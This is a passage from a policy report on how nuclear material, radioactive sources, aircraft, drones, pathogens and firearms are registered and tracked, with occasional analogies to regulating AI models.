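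The IAEA wanted the operator to cut the cabinets open. The operator objected, and the argument continued until a campaign group, the Nuclear Control Institute, made the discrepancy public. Cleaning out and replacing the old equipment cost $100 million. In November 1996 the operator announced that it had reduced the unexplained amount to less than 10 kg. Most of the plutonium had been in the cabinets all along, but Lyman treats the case as a failure of safeguards, and on timing it clearly was, since the deadline for this kind of material is one month.

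The reprocessing plant at Tokai had a larger gap. In January 2003 Japan admitted that, since 1977, the plant had measured 206 kg less plutonium than the incoming fuel was supposed to contain, a difference of nearly 3%. A few months later it revised the figure to 59 kg, which was still about seven significant quantities. It said that 106 kg had gone into liquid waste, 12 kg had stayed in the fuel's metal casings and 29 kg had decayed into a different element. Lyman doubts that anyone could know these amounts so precisely.

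A more serious failure happened at THORP, a reprocessing plant at Sellafield in north-west England. In 2001 its operator, BNFL, and Euratom, the European safeguards authority, said that the plant's system for frequent balances was "fully operational". About three years later, a pipe feeding one of the two tanks where staff measured incoming material began to leak. About 83 cubic metres of dissolved fuel escaped. Lyman says it contained an estimated 19 tonnes of uranium and 190 kg of plutonium. The plutonium came to about 24 significant quantities.

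Nobody noticed the leak for eight months. The safeguards department gave the first warning in March 2005, when it found a discrepancy while several safety instruments were out of order. Staff confirmed the leak a month later. BNFL then explained that the accounts were designed to give overall balances, not to track material in near real time, which was hard to reconcile with what it had said in 2001.

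The plutonium never left the building, so the leak did not test whether containment and surveillance, such as cameras at the exits, would have caught a thief. But it is strong evidence that frequent balances could miss a very large loss for months, even at a modern plant whose operator wanted them to work. Lyman found no sign that Euratom, which had access to the plant's data and ran its own tests, had done any better.

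### Iran's missing year

Inspectors had access to the plants at Tokai and THORP, but the accounting there was not precise enough. In Iran, they had a precise figure before they lost access.

On 13 June 2025 Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear facilities, and the United States attacked three of them on 22 June. The IAEA stopped inspections when the bombing began and had withdrawn its inspectors from the country by the end of the month. It estimates that on 13 June Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%, of which its inspectors had verified 432.9 kg. The IAEA has no figure for any later date and can't say where the uranium is now.

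Uranium enriched to 60% is a short technical step from weapons grade. At that level, 440.9 kg would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities. This fits IAEA head Rafael Grossi's warning that the stock could be enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran decided to build them. The 8 kg that inspectors had not verified contains less than a fifth of a significant quantity, so it makes little difference to the total. Iran has long maintained that its programme is peaceful.

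In July 2025 Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA. In September the two sides agreed on a way to resume inspections, but Iran declared that agreement over in November. In February 2026 the IAEA told Iran that satellite images showed regular traffic at the entrance to tunnels at Isfahan, where Iran had stored some of its highly enriched uranium. The images could not show what the vehicles were carrying. The IAEA asked to visit, and Iran replied that the site had been illegally attacked. Later that month the United States and Israel attacked Iran again.

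Since then inspectors have visited only the Bushehr power station, which runs on low-enriched Russian fuel. Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat* (2026) reports that they were last there in mid-September and still could not verify the stock as of 13 November. The IAEA's guidelines call for checking such material every month.

Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025. Inspectors planned to visit it the next day, but the bombing started that day. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the IAEA still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. The IAEA would have had the plans much sooner under the rule on early design information, but Iran had stopped applying that rule in 2021, in the same month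 that it stopped following the additional protocol.

Iran argues that it cannot discuss monitoring while the American president threatens to bomb its nuclear sites. It also complains about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its programme, and says the IAEA must keep what it learns confidential. The objection is partly self-serving, since refusing inspection would also suit a government with something to hide. But a government that tells inspectors where it has moved its uranium does have to worry that the information will help an enemy, a risk Dutch officials did not have to consider with their register in 1938.

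The IAEA's board had found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement on 12 June 2025, the day before the first attack, over older failures to cooperate. The IAEA's statute requires the board to report a breach to the UN Security Council. The UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), a joint statement with France, Germany and the United States, says the board delayed the report at successive meetings to give Iran more time. On 9 September 2026, the board voted to report the breach by 23 votes to 3, with eight abstentions.

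Very little is likely to follow, because China and Russia voted against the resolution and both can veto action by the Security Council. They and Iran say the decision lacks a legal basis. Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) contrasts the current situation with 2006, when a similar report led to demands and then a series of sanctions.

If inspectors return, they will have to measure everything again, because they will lack more than a year of seals and camera footage. They will find it hard to tell whether missing uranium is buried under a collapsed building or was taken away. Members of the team that designed the safeguards at Rokkasho wrote that open cooperation between the inspectors, the government and the operator had mattered more than anything else. Lyman concluded from this that even excellent safeguards would probably fail against a hostile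 state. In Iran the inspectors knew at once that they had lost sight of the material, but they could not regain sight of it on their own.

### Radioactive sources

Radiation from the sealed sources in hospital machines and industrial gauges can burn or kill someone who handles a strong source without protection. Someone could also deliberately scatter the radioactive material, for instance with ordinary explosives in a dirty bomb, but these sources cannot produce a nuclear explosion.

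The worst accident of this kind began around the end of 1985, when a private clinic in Goiânia, Brazil, moved to new premises and left behind a cancer-treatment machine containing caesium-137. The clinic did not tell the licensing authority, though its licence required it to. In September 1987 scavengers took the machine apart for scrap and broke open the caesium capsule, and people shared the glowing powder with family and friends. Four people died, and the authorities had to check more than 100,000 for contamination.

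Radioactive sources are much easier to register than plutonium in a pipe. Each strong source is a solid object with a maker, a model and a serial number, so checking whether one is missing doesn't require a balance equation. The difficulty is deciding which sources are worth registering, because there are very many and most are weak.

The IAEA sorts radioactive sources into five categories. For each radioactive substance, it has calculated the amount, called D, that could cause severe injury if nobody controlled it. A source of at least 1,000 times D is in Category 1. Category 2 runs from 10 to 1,000 times D, and Category 3 from 1 to 10 times. For caesium-137, Category 2 starts at 1 terabecquerel, which means a trillion atoms decaying every second. For cobalt-60, which gives off more penetrating radiation, it starts at 0.3 terabecquerels. The Goiânia source was in Category 2.

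The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates civilian nuclear material in the United States, has run a National Source Tracking System for the top two categories of radioactive source since 2009. Anyone who makes, sends, receives, dismantles or disposes of a Category 1 or 2 source must report it by the end of the next working day. Each January, licence holders compare what they have with the official record and correct any mistakes. The system records who has each source but doesn't follow it in transit. A shipment that one company reports sending and no company reports receiving stands out quickly.

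Only a licensed business may buy or possess a strong radioactive source, and its licence limits what it can hold. Each source must also be entered in the tracking system. Unlike a population register or car register, this system therefore starts from a list of businesses that a regulator has already approved.

### Amounts that add up

The tracking threshold applies to each source separately. Two sources of 6 times D are both in Category 3, so neither has to be in the system, even though together they contain 12 times D, which is a Category 2 amount. American security rules require a business that keeps enough smaller sources in one place to guard them as if they were one large source. This works if the business is honest and knows the rules.

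The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, has tested the system with undercover purchases. In 2007 its investigators got a licence and arranged to buy many small sources that together would have reached Category 3. The NRC responded by tightening its checks on new applicants.

In a second test, published in 2016, the investigators applied for three licences. Regulators turned down two but granted the third. With that licence, the investigators secured agreements to buy Category 3 sources that would have added up to a Category 2 quantity. In a third test, published in 2022, two sellers shipped Category 3 amounts. The investigators refused delivery and had the material returned safely. The GAO concluded that a real buyer could have combined such purchases to reach Category 2.

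These attempts show that the gap stayed open for fifteen years after the first warning, but there were too few of them to show how often a criminal would succeed. The failures were in licensing and in checks on buyers rather than in the tracking system, which did not cover sales below its threshold.

The NRC had considered lowering that threshold to include Category 3 sources, but the proposal failed in 2009 when its commissioners split two to two. After the 2016 test, the GAO recommended including them. The NRC's staff studied the idea again and advised against it because they thought the cost would outweigh the benefit. The commission instead chose a narrower rule to improve checks on buyers. In 2022 the GAO urged the NRC to require such checks at once, but it kept to its ordinary rule-making process, which takes years.

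This reflects a disagreement about what the threshold should measure. The value of D depends on direct injury from radiation, and by that standard a Category 3 source mainly endangers people close to it. In 2019 the GAO argued that this standard misses the most likely damage from a dirty bomb. Even if the radiation kills nobody, people can die in a hurried evacuation, and clearing a contaminated district could cost billions of dollars. The NRC disagreed and kept its approach. If the GAO is right about the damage, a Category 3 source belongs in the tracking system even if nobody combines it with another.

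## Registering and tracking aircraft and drones

Aircraft are as easy to list as radioactive sources, but they can reach another country within an hour or two, so governments both register and track them. A legal register names the state and the owner responsible for each aircraft, and a live radio signal gives its position, but either system can fail while the other works.

### One aircraft, one nationality

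The international rules come from the *Convention on International Civil Aviation* (1944), usually known as the Chicago Convention. Under Article 17, an aircraft has the nationality of the state that registers it. Under Article 18, an aircraft cannot be validly registered in two states at once, though an owner can move it from one register to another. Article 19 leaves the conditions of registration to each state's laws. Article 20 requires every aircraft on an international flight to display its nationality and registration marks. These begin with a prefix for the state, such as N for the United States or 9M for Malaysia, followed by more letters or numbers. Under Article 21, a state must tell any other member state, on request, who owns a particular aircraft on its register.

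The Chicago Convention ensures that exactly one government is responsible for each civil aircraft and can answer questions about it, but there is no world register of aircraft. Article 3 excludes aircraft used in military, customs and police services.

American aircraft registration is stricter than the simple listing Friedman described, because officials can refuse an applicant. The owner must generally be a citizen, a permanent resident or a qualifying company, and flying an unregistered aircraft is illegal. The aircraft needs a separate certificate of airworthiness, and its pilot needs a licence.

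### From the register to the controller's screen

N709PS was a regional jet that PSA Airlines flew for American Airlines. To register such a jet, the owner sends an application and evidence of ownership to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which issues a certificate and a mark to paint on the aircraft. The register entry also includes a 24-bit address, made up of 24 ones and zeros, which allows about 16.8 million combinations. Software for searching the American register, such as cyanheads' *faa-aircraft-registry-mcp-server*, shows this address with the aircraft's make, engine and owner.

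A technician enters the address into the aircraft's transponder, a radio that answers radar pulses from the ground with the aircraft's address and altitude. The direction of the reply and the time it takes give the aircraft's position. The controller's computer matches the reply to a flight plan and puts a label beside the dot on the screen. On the evening of 29 January 2025, the label for N709PS was American Airlines flight 5342. The flight number identifies the trip, and the aircraft keeps the same mark and address from one trip to the next.

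In a newer system, ADS-B (automatic dependent surveillance–broadcast), an aircraft determines its position by satellite navigation and broadcasts it about once a second with its address, altitude and speed, without needing a pulse from the ground. Sending this signal is called ADS-B Out, and receiving it from other aircraft to show them to the pilot is called ADS-B In. Since January 2020, American rules have required ADS-B Out above 10,000 feet and around the busier airports, but they do not require ADS-B In.

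Air traffic control uses both radar and ADS-B. ADS-B is usually more precise and much cheaper to receive, but it depends on what the aircraft's own equipment sends. This makes it like a plant operator's declaration of its plutonium, while radar is like an inspector's measurement.

### Owners the FAA does not check

The American register covers about 300,000 civil aircraft. The Government Accountability Office's *FAA Needs to Better Prevent, Detect, and Respond to Fraud and Abuse* (2020) found that the FAA generally took applicants' word that they were eligible. It did not verify their identity, address or ownership of the aircraft. Some owners register through shell companies, so a correct entry may not reveal who controls the aircraft.

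This matters most to police trying to trace an aircraft that was used to carry drugs or bought to launder money. A bank that lends against a jet has its own reasons to check the papers, but a trafficker who pays cash may never face such a check. None of this shows how many of the 300,000 entries are false.

GAO made 15 recommendations, including that the FAA collect and verify key information on owners, and the FAA agreed with all of them. Four years later it had carried out three, according to raytodd.blog's *US aircraft registration risks remain from efforts to obscure ownership information* (2024). Investigators have since lost another possible source of ownership information because, according to Ryan's *Treasury Ends Reporting Requirement For U.S. Aircraft LLCs* (2026), American companies that own aircraft no longer have to tell the Treasury who ultimately owns the companies.

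In January 2026 the FAA ordered the surrender of certificates it had issued to Southern Aircraft Consultancy, a company that held aircraft in trust for their real owners, because it had decided that the registrations were invalid. The law firm Greenberg Traurig estimated in *FAA Orders Surrender of Aircraft Registration Certificates Issued to Southern Aircraft Consultancy* that this could affect more than 800 aircraft. Owners who applied again could fly within the continental United States on a copy of the application, but aircraft abroad had to stay on the ground until the FAA confirmed their new registration.

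This is close to the off-switch that Hadfield wants for AI models. It works for aircraft because flying without valid registration is illegal and an airliner is hard to hide. It is also imprecise, since it can ground people whose only mistake was their choice of trustee.

### Flight MH370

Malaysia Airlines flight MH370 disappeared on 8 March 2014, after leaving Kuala Lumpur for Beijing early that morning with 239 people on board. The Boeing 777 was properly registered as 9M-MRO, and everyone knew which airline was responsible for it. About 40 minutes after takeoff, as it was passing from Malaysian to Vietnamese air traffic control, its transponder stopped replying to radar signals.

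Military radar, which detects reflections from an aircraft's body and needs no reply, recorded the aircraft turning back across Malaysia and out over the Andaman Sea. But for some time controllers in each country thought those in the other might know where it was, and Malaysia took about four hours to start a rescue operation.

Most of what investigators know about the rest of the flight comes from its satellite link. About once an hour, the aircraft's equipment exchanged an automatic signal with a satellite. These signals contained no position, but the delay in each reply showed how far the aircraft was from the satellite, which placed it somewhere on a huge ring on the Earth's surface. Small shifts in frequency suggested that it had flown south. The last signal came more than seven hours after take-off. Searchers scanned 120,000 square kilometres of the Indian Ocean floor without finding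 the wreck, and governments suspended that search in January 2017.

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets standards under the Chicago Convention, responded with two rules. One has required airlines since November 2018 to record the position of large passenger aircraft over the oceans at least every 15 minutes. An airliner flying at 900 kilometres an hour covers 225 kilometres in that time, so the rule narrows a search but may still leave a very large area.

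The second rule requires a distress tracker, which must start transmitting automatically when the aircraft is in danger, for example when it dives steeply or loses all engine power. The tracker must then provide a position at least once a minute, or about every 15 kilometres at cruising speed. An airliner flying steadily in the wrong direction might not trigger it until the fuel ran out, but the last positions would then lead searchers to the wreck.

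The distress rule applies only to aeroplanes that have a maximum take-off weight above 27 tonnes and received their first certificate of airworthiness in 2024 or later. The weight threshold includes most jet airliners but leaves out many smaller turboprops. The missing 777 was far above the threshold, but an airline could still fly a 777 of the same age without a distress tracker. Airliners often stay in service for more than 20 years, so the aircraft exempt because of their age will be replaced slowly.

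### The collision in Washington

Flight 5342 was about to land at Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport when it collided with an Army Black Hawk helicopter, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. The helicopter was not broadcasting ADS-B. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, concluded that this did not contribute to the collision, but Congress has argued about the military's exemption since the crash.

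NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy (2026) told Congress in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* that the helicopter's transponder was still answering radar, so the controller had its position and speed. She added that the jet had no ADS-B In, so a broadcast from the helicopter would not have given the jet's pilots a better warning.

The Army did not have to broadcast on that flight. The rules exempt military aircraft on sensitive government missions, and the Pentagon counted the flight as sensitive because of its route and landing sites, even though it was a pilot's yearly assessment. The crew probably tried to broadcast anyway. About eight minutes before the collision, they switched the transponder to a mode that should have turned on ADS-B Out, although Army crews were not supposed to change modes in flight.

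The helicopter sent no ADS-B broadcast because its transponder's settings were wrong, probably since installation in April 2023. The Army's check after installation missed the fault, and the Army had no regular check that might have found it later. The helicopter did not appear in the ADS-B data for 21 months. A broken solder joint also made the transponder send the wrong 24-bit address, but this caused no confusion that night because no other aircraft in the area was using that address.

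Tracking data had shown for years that the airspace was dangerous. Between January 2018 and February 2025, an aeroplane and a helicopter on one of two Washington routes came within 1,000 feet of each other 4,067 times, including 348 times when the gap was 500 feet or less. A helicopter at the highest recommended altitude on one stretch would pass about 75 feet below an aeroplane approaching the runway that flight 5342 was using. The FAA's rules called for a yearly review of such routes, but the agency could not produce records of any for Washington.

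The controller was handling up to 12 aircraft, and automatic warnings of possible collisions were common in the tower. A warning was audible during 18 of the controller's transmissions in the last half hour. Homendy cites research estimating that 81 to 87% of these warnings are a nuisance, which makes people slower to react to a real one.

ADS-B In might have helped more than another warning in the tower. In an NTSB simulation, a receiver with spoken alerts warned the jet's crew 59 seconds before the collision and gave the helicopter's direction and distance. The jet's older system warned them about 20 seconds before, and the only spoken words were "Traffic, traffic". The helicopter's pilots had tablets that could display the jet, but they were flying low at night with night-vision goggles and were probably not looking at the tablets.

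A receiver of this kind works best if every aircraft broadcasts, so the NTSB still wanted the Army to change its practice. The military has a reasonable case for some exemptions, because anyone, including a foreign intelligence service, can pick up an ADS-B signal. An exemption for a pilot's yearly test seems harder to justify.

Congress first dealt with the exemption in the defence act for the 2026 financial year. FLYING Magazine reported that the act requires military training flights within 30 miles of Washington to broadcast their position, but officials can waive the requirement. Homendy called the waiver "an unacceptable risk to the flying public", according to Plane & Pilot's *ROTOR Act Set for Passage in Senate*.

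On 7 December 2026, leaders in both houses agreed on a stronger bill, the ROTOR Act. Routine flights, proficiency flights and flights carrying other federal officials would no longer count as sensitive missions, so a flight like the Black Hawk's would probably have to broadcast. Special mission aircraft would keep an exception. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Deal Reached on Bipartisan ROTOR ACT* (2026) says that auditors would compare how often agencies used the exemption before and after the change.

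The bill would also require ADS-B In by the end of 2031 on aircraft that must already have ADS-B Out. It is not yet law. Walsh (2026), in *Congress Reaches Deal On ROTOR Act, Expanding ADS-B In Requirements*, expects both houses to consider it in a larger package at the end of the year, and it would then need the president's signature. Daleo (2026), in *Congress Strikes Deal on ADS-B Legislation*, reports that 47 of the NTSB's 50 recommendations after the collision remain open.

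### Why drones over 250 grams

Aircraft owners were a fairly small group who expected paperwork until cheap drones became available. In December 2015, the FAA began requiring owners of small drones to register online for $5. Hobbyists received one number to put on every drone they owned, so the register listed people rather than machines.

The duty applied to drones weighing more than 250 grams. That figure came from a task force of manufacturers, retailers and pilots' groups, which started from research suggesting that an object hitting someone's head with 80 joules of energy has about a 30% chance of killing them. A 250-gram drone falling at 25 metres per second has almost exactly that much energy:

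½ × 0.25 kg × (25 m/s)² = 78 joules

The task force then estimated how often such a death would occur. It assumed that a drone fails once in every 100 hours of flight, over a city with 10,000 people per square mile, or about 0.0039 per square metre. One person in five is outdoors, and a head presents a target of 0.02 square metres. Multiplying these together gives the expected number of deaths per hour of flight:

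0.01 × 0.0039 × 0.2 × 0.02 × 0.3 ≈ 0.00000005

That is about one death in 20 million hours, which the task force thought low enough to exempt lighter drones from registration. The physics is simple, but the failure rate was a guess, and a drone that failed ten times as often would kill ten times as many people. The calculation also leaves out other harms, such as collisions with aircraft and invasions of privacy. The European Union uses the same 250-gram limit, but also requires registration for people who fly lighter drones with cameras, unless the drone is a toy.

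Manufacturers soon designed drones to weigh less than the threshold. In 2019 the Chinese company DJI launched the Mavic Mini, which weighed 249 grams. It sold a 199-gram version with a smaller battery in Japan, where the limit was then 200 grams. Japan lowered its limit to 100 grams in 2022. A limit on training compute would give AI developers a similar target to stay below.

Making drones lighter to avoid registration is a better response than bricking up windows to avoid a window tax, because a lighter drone is less dangerous to the people underneath it. The weight threshold therefore did some good even where it produced no registrations. But it also let people fly a growing number of capable camera drones for fun without registering them.

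### A hobbyist goes to court

In 2012 Congress barred the FAA from making any rule "regarding a model aircraft". John Taylor, a hobbyist, argued that the registration rule violated this ban. The FAA replied that the law had always required aircraft to be registered, and that the agency had only stopped exempting models.

In May 2017, a federal appeals court sided with Taylor in Taylor v. Huerta, finding that the FAA had imposed new duties and penalties on people it had never regulated in this way. Judge Brett Kavanaugh wrote, "Statutory interpretation does not get much simpler." By then more than 800,000 people had registered. The FAA offered to refund hobbyists' $5 and invited them to stay on the list voluntarily.

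Congress restored the registration rule that December, in a defence act, and repealed the 2012 ban the following year. The court had ruled on whether an agency could extend an old law to a new product after Congress had told it not to, and had not objected to registering drones in itself.

### Remote ID

A number on a drone is of little use to someone watching from the ground, so since September 2023 the FAA has also required most registered drones to broadcast a live signal called Remote ID. The signal gives the drone's identifier and the positions of the drone and its pilot, and anyone nearby can pick it up on a phone with a suitable app. It doesn't include the pilot's name, but the FAA can match the identifier to its records and pass the details to the police.

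The owner of an older drone can attach a small broadcasting module or fly at an approved site. Drones under 250 grams that people fly only for recreation don't need registration or Remote ID. An earlier version of the rule would also have made drones report over the internet, so that officials could follow them from anywhere, but the FAA dropped this requirement after objections.

The FAA held off enforcement until March 2024, partly because modules were hard to buy. Compliance since then is hard to judge from official records, because drones whose owners ignore both rules are neither registered nor broadcasting Remote ID. Counting them requires separate equipment, such as radar or a receiver that detects their control signals. Police have been slow to use the system. In 2024 federal auditors found that local forces often knew little about Remote ID and that the FAA had no timetable for giving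 them direct access to registration details.

Remote ID helps most with careless pilots who fly near an airport without realising it is forbidden. Someone planning an attack can avoid being tracked by building a drone from parts or disabling the signal. Hiding an airliner is much harder, because controllers expect the flight and can look for it on radar.

### Who may watch

ADS-B signals are not encrypted, and a cheap antenna can receive them. Thousands of hobbyists share this data on public websites, so anyone can follow an aircraft on a map and look up its owner in the register.

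*How to Track Private Jets With Public Data* (Resistance Kitty, 2026), an activist's guide, encourages readers to track rich people who preach thrift but fly by private jet. A more serious case for public access comes from the mid-2000s, when plane-spotters' records of registration marks helped journalists show that the CIA was secretly flying prisoners between countries on jets registered to shell companies. Officials with access to a confidential register would have been unlikely to publish this.

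Owners have good arguments too. In a letter to the FAA, the American aircraft owners' and pilots' association AOPA (2026) and three other groups warned of harassment, identity theft and risks to medical patients and government officials on board. They argue that the law requires owners to give their names and addresses, and that the government should use this information only for the original purposes. European law limits the use of personal data in the same way. AOPA objects in particular to airports using the register to collect fees, though toll roads bill car owners in much the same way.

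A 2024 law required the FAA to let private aircraft owners keep their details from public display. Since March 2025, owners have been able to ask the agency to remove their names and addresses from its public websites. The FAA's *Request to Withhold Aircraft Ownership Data* limits this to aircraft in private use, so it excludes government aircraft and aircraft that carry paying members of the public. The owner must sign the request and can later reverse it.

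The FAA still has the information. So do some professionals with special access, including registration lawyers and the companies that check ownership before a sale, according to *New Privacy Protections for Aircraft Owners Issued by the Federal Aviation Administration* (Lapayowker, 2025).

Removing an owner's name from the register does not stop the aircraft from broadcasting its address. AOPA's *FAA enables aircraft registration privacy* describes a separate FAA programme that offers some owners an alternative ADS-B address that outsiders can't look up in the register. But the registration mark is still on the aircraft, and a spotter who photographs it at an airport can connect it to the signal. Copies of the register from before 2025 also still exist. These measures will deter casually curious people better than determined stalkers or journalists.

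The FAA has also considered withholding owners' personal details by default. Its request for comments drew more than 300 replies, and AIN's *Aircraft Transaction Pros Air Concerns About Privacy NPRM* (2025) reports that airport officials and lawyers who handle aircraft sales warned of financial and legal problems. The GAO's findings are another reason for caution, because as long as the FAA does not verify who owns an aircraft, outsiders who can read the register are one of the few checks on false entries. It would be safer for the FAA to start verifying owners before it hides their names from the public.

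## Pathogens and firearms: things that can be copied or made at home

Enriched uranium and airliners come from a few plants that are very expensive to build, so officials can start with the makers when registering either. But pathogens reproduce, and many dangerous ones also occur in nature. People can also finish a gun at home from parts, so no factory or shop has a record of it.

### Permission to hold a pathogen

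The United States keeps a list of "select agents", the germs and toxins it considers a severe threat to people, animals or crops. The list includes the causes of anthrax, smallpox and foot-and-mouth disease. According to the National Academies' *United States High-Containment Biological Labs and Regulations*, Congress set up the system in 1996 to control the transport of these agents, then extended it to possession and use in 2001 and 2002. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Department of Agriculture run it together.

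A laboratory that wants to work with a listed agent must apply to the Federal Select Agent Program. In its application, the laboratory states which agents it wants, what it will do with them, which rooms it will use and who will have access. It also names a responsible official, who answers to the government for the laboratory's compliance. The FBI checks each person named against criminal, immigration and terrorism records. Inspectors visit before the laboratory gets its certificate, which it must normally renew every three years. The laboratory needs separate approval to send an agent to another laboratory.

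In Friedman's terms, all this is licensing, although the programme calls it registration. With some exemptions, nobody may keep a listed agent without a certificate, which officials can suspend or revoke.

At the end of 2024 the Federal Select Agent Program had 230 registered organisations and 8,902 approved people, and had carried out 196 inspections that year. The program barred 18 people after FBI checks, most often because they were in the country unlawfully or had a serious criminal conviction. Four appealed and all lost. Approval can take years, and one application that officials granted in 2024 had arrived in 2019.

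The system used to be much larger. In September 2009 it covered 388 organisations and 13,609 people, according to *Responsible Research with Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2009), a study by the National Research Council, an American scientific advisory body. Organisations that leave usually say they no longer need the agents, so it is unclear how many left because the rules were too much trouble. The government also removed five agents from the list in January 2025, including three related bacteria that many laboratories had registered to hold.

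Laboratories reported nine losses, 273 releases and no thefts in 2024. The term "release" covers any incident that may have exposed a worker, such as a needle-stick or faulty protective equipment. None of the 273 releases made anybody ill.

Unregistered laboratories reported most of the releases (190 of 273), and their staff made up 876 of the 945 people who received medical monitoring or treatment afterwards. A hospital laboratory may open a patient's sample before anyone knows what is in it. Nuclear inspectors do not have this problem, because plutonium does not turn up in blood samples. In 2024 laboratories told the programme of 1,484 cases in which they had identified a listed agent in a specimen. An unregistered laboratory that identifies one must destroy the sample, send it to a registered laboratory or apply to register.

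### Why counting vials fails

In August 2008 the FBI announced its conclusion that a researcher at an army laboratory had mailed the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. The White House asked for advice on laboratory security, and the National Research Council considered, among other questions, what kind of records a laboratory should keep.

The rules at the time required an up-to-date inventory of every listed agent in long-term storage. It had to show how many containers the laboratory had acquired, where it kept them, and who had taken them out and put them back. This is similar to how a nuclear plant accounts for plutonium.

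Material accounts reveal theft only if the stolen material is missing from the stock. With a living organism, a worker can remove an amount too small to notice, return the vial to the freezer and grow a new stock elsewhere, leaving the number of vials unchanged. Stocks can also grow without any deliveries. An AI model's weights can also be stolen without anything going missing, since copying the file leaves the original in place.

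The study therefore advised the government to stop requiring laboratories to count vials or otherwise measure quantities of living agents, except in shipments between laboratories. It called such measures "both unreliable and counter-productive, yielding a false sense of security". It did not ask to change the rules on quantities of toxins, which cannot reproduce. It said laboratories should instead record which agents they have, where they are kept, what they are for, and who has access to them and when. The committee wanted these records to cover the dishes and animals in daily use as well as the frozen archive. For enforcement, it favoured entry and exit logs and electronic identity cards.

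Counting vials still has some value, because a missing vial needs an explanation, even though a full rack doesn't show that nothing was taken. The explanation usually seems to be mundane. Eight of the nine losses in 2024 were record-keeping errors, such as staff using up or destroying a sample without updating the inventory, and the laboratory recovered the material in the ninth. The absence of reported thefts is only weak reassurance, since a careful thief would leave the inventory looking correct.

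Access controls do little to stop someone who is authorized to be there. The army researcher worked with anthrax as part of his job, and died before prosecutors could bring charges. A criminal records check can identify people with a criminal past, but it cannot predict what an approved scientist will do next year. The National Research Council found no test that could reliably screen out potential terrorists, and thought lie detectors would wrongly flag too many loyal employees while missing real threats.

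The committee also considered requiring a second person to watch anyone handling these agents, as with nuclear weapons. The heads of the country's main maximum-containment laboratories argued that an observer with no other task would add distraction and stress to work that is already dangerous. Even a careful observer might not see someone take a tiny amount. The committee recommended that people working alone stay in contact with a colleague when the risks justified it, mainly for safety. For security, it relied on access logs and on a workplace where staff would notice and report worrying changes in a colleague.

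Logging who enters a room is probably a better system than counting vials, although it is less reassuring than a count that adds up. A correct count is no help to investigators after an incident, but the log gives them a list of names.

### Smallpox in a cardboard box

Controlling access also depends on knowing that the material exists. The World Health Organization (WHO) declared smallpox eradicated in 1980, and an international agreement allowed only two laboratories to keep the virus, one at the CDC and one in Russia. On 1 July 2014, a government scientist clearing out a shared cold room at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) campus found 12 cardboard boxes that belonged to someone else. They held 327 glass vials, six of them labelled as smallpox virus.

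The labels suggested that the vials dated from between 1946 and 1964, before the building existed. The FDA (2016), whose laboratories used the cold room, could not establish who had made them or how they got there. Its scientists had worked in the building since 1972. The one who found the boxes had used the cold room since 1992 and remembered that it was not empty even then. CIDRAP, an infectious-disease news service, reported in *More problems shutter CDC labs, prompt review* that tests found live smallpox virus in the vials.

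The FDA did not make a complete inventory of its laboratories in 1980, when governments were gathering up the remaining smallpox, or in 2003, when the new select agent rules took effect, though both were obvious occasions to do so. Several laboratories shared the cold room, and nobody was responsible for all of its contents. According to CIDRAP's *Panel's smallpox sample probe yields policy recommendations, lingering questions*, an independent panel reached similar conclusions and warned that the same thing could happen with polio once that disease is gone.

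The response was also rather casual, given that smallpox was involved. About five hours passed before anyone told the NIH official responsible for select agents, and a senior scientist then carried the boxes by hand to another building. Nobody was infected, and the CDC destroyed the smallpox vials in February 2015 while WHO officials watched.

In the programme's terms, finding these vials was a "discovery" rather than a loss. *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* (2024), a rule proposed by the CDC, defines a loss as failing to account for an agent that an organisation knows it has, and a discovery as finding one that nobody knew about. It would also require organisations to report discoveries. The distinction is useful because the two failures need different remedies. A better inventory system would not have listed the boxes, because staff would have entered only the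 samples they knew about.

Checking for forgotten samples meant opening every box, but it was feasible: the FDA searched all its storage areas in the months after the discovery. It now requires a named person to be responsible for each storage unit. The virologist Peter Jahrling doubted that such searches find everything, telling Reardon (2014), in *Vials of Smallpox Virus Found Unsecured at NIH*, "You could lock down and count every ampoule and still not find it." In 2024 the Federal Select Agent Program told the FBI about two smaller discoveries of listed agents that were either outside registered rooms or not recorded in the inventory.

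### Canada's register of rifles and shotguns

Guns are easier to count than pathogens because they are solid objects that last for decades and usually have serial numbers. A central register therefore looks more promising for guns, and Canada tried one.

In December 1989 a gunman murdered 14 women at an engineering school in Montreal. Canada had registered handguns since 1934, and the Firearms Act of 1995 extended registration to ordinary rifles and shotguns, known as long guns. The Act also required every gun owner to have a licence. Owners had until the start of 2003 to register their long guns.

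The justice department told Parliament in 1995 that the programme would cost C$119 million and raise C$117 million in fees, for a net cost of C$2 million. In December 2002 the auditor general, Sheila Fraser, reported that the cost would exceed C$1 billion by 2005, with only about C$140 million in fees. Her main complaint was that the department had not kept Parliament informed. A later audit put the net cost through March 2005 at C$946 million, nearly 500 times the original net estimate.

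The billion dollars or more that opponents often cited as the cost of the long-gun register also covered owner licensing and other parts of the programme. By 2010 the expensive part was over. An evaluation for the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, which by then ran the system, estimated that ending long-gun registration would save less than C$4 million a year. These figures are a strong reason to criticise how Canada built the register, but a much weaker reason to scrap it once it was running.

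By the end, the register listed about seven million long guns. Nobody knows what share of the total that was, because the only way to count unregistered guns was to ask their owners. Government surveys suggested that Canadians owned about eight million guns of all kinds, and gun groups thought the true number was much higher. Several provinces refused to prosecute people who had not registered their guns. From 2006, a new federal government that wanted to abolish the register protected many of these people with repeated amnesties.

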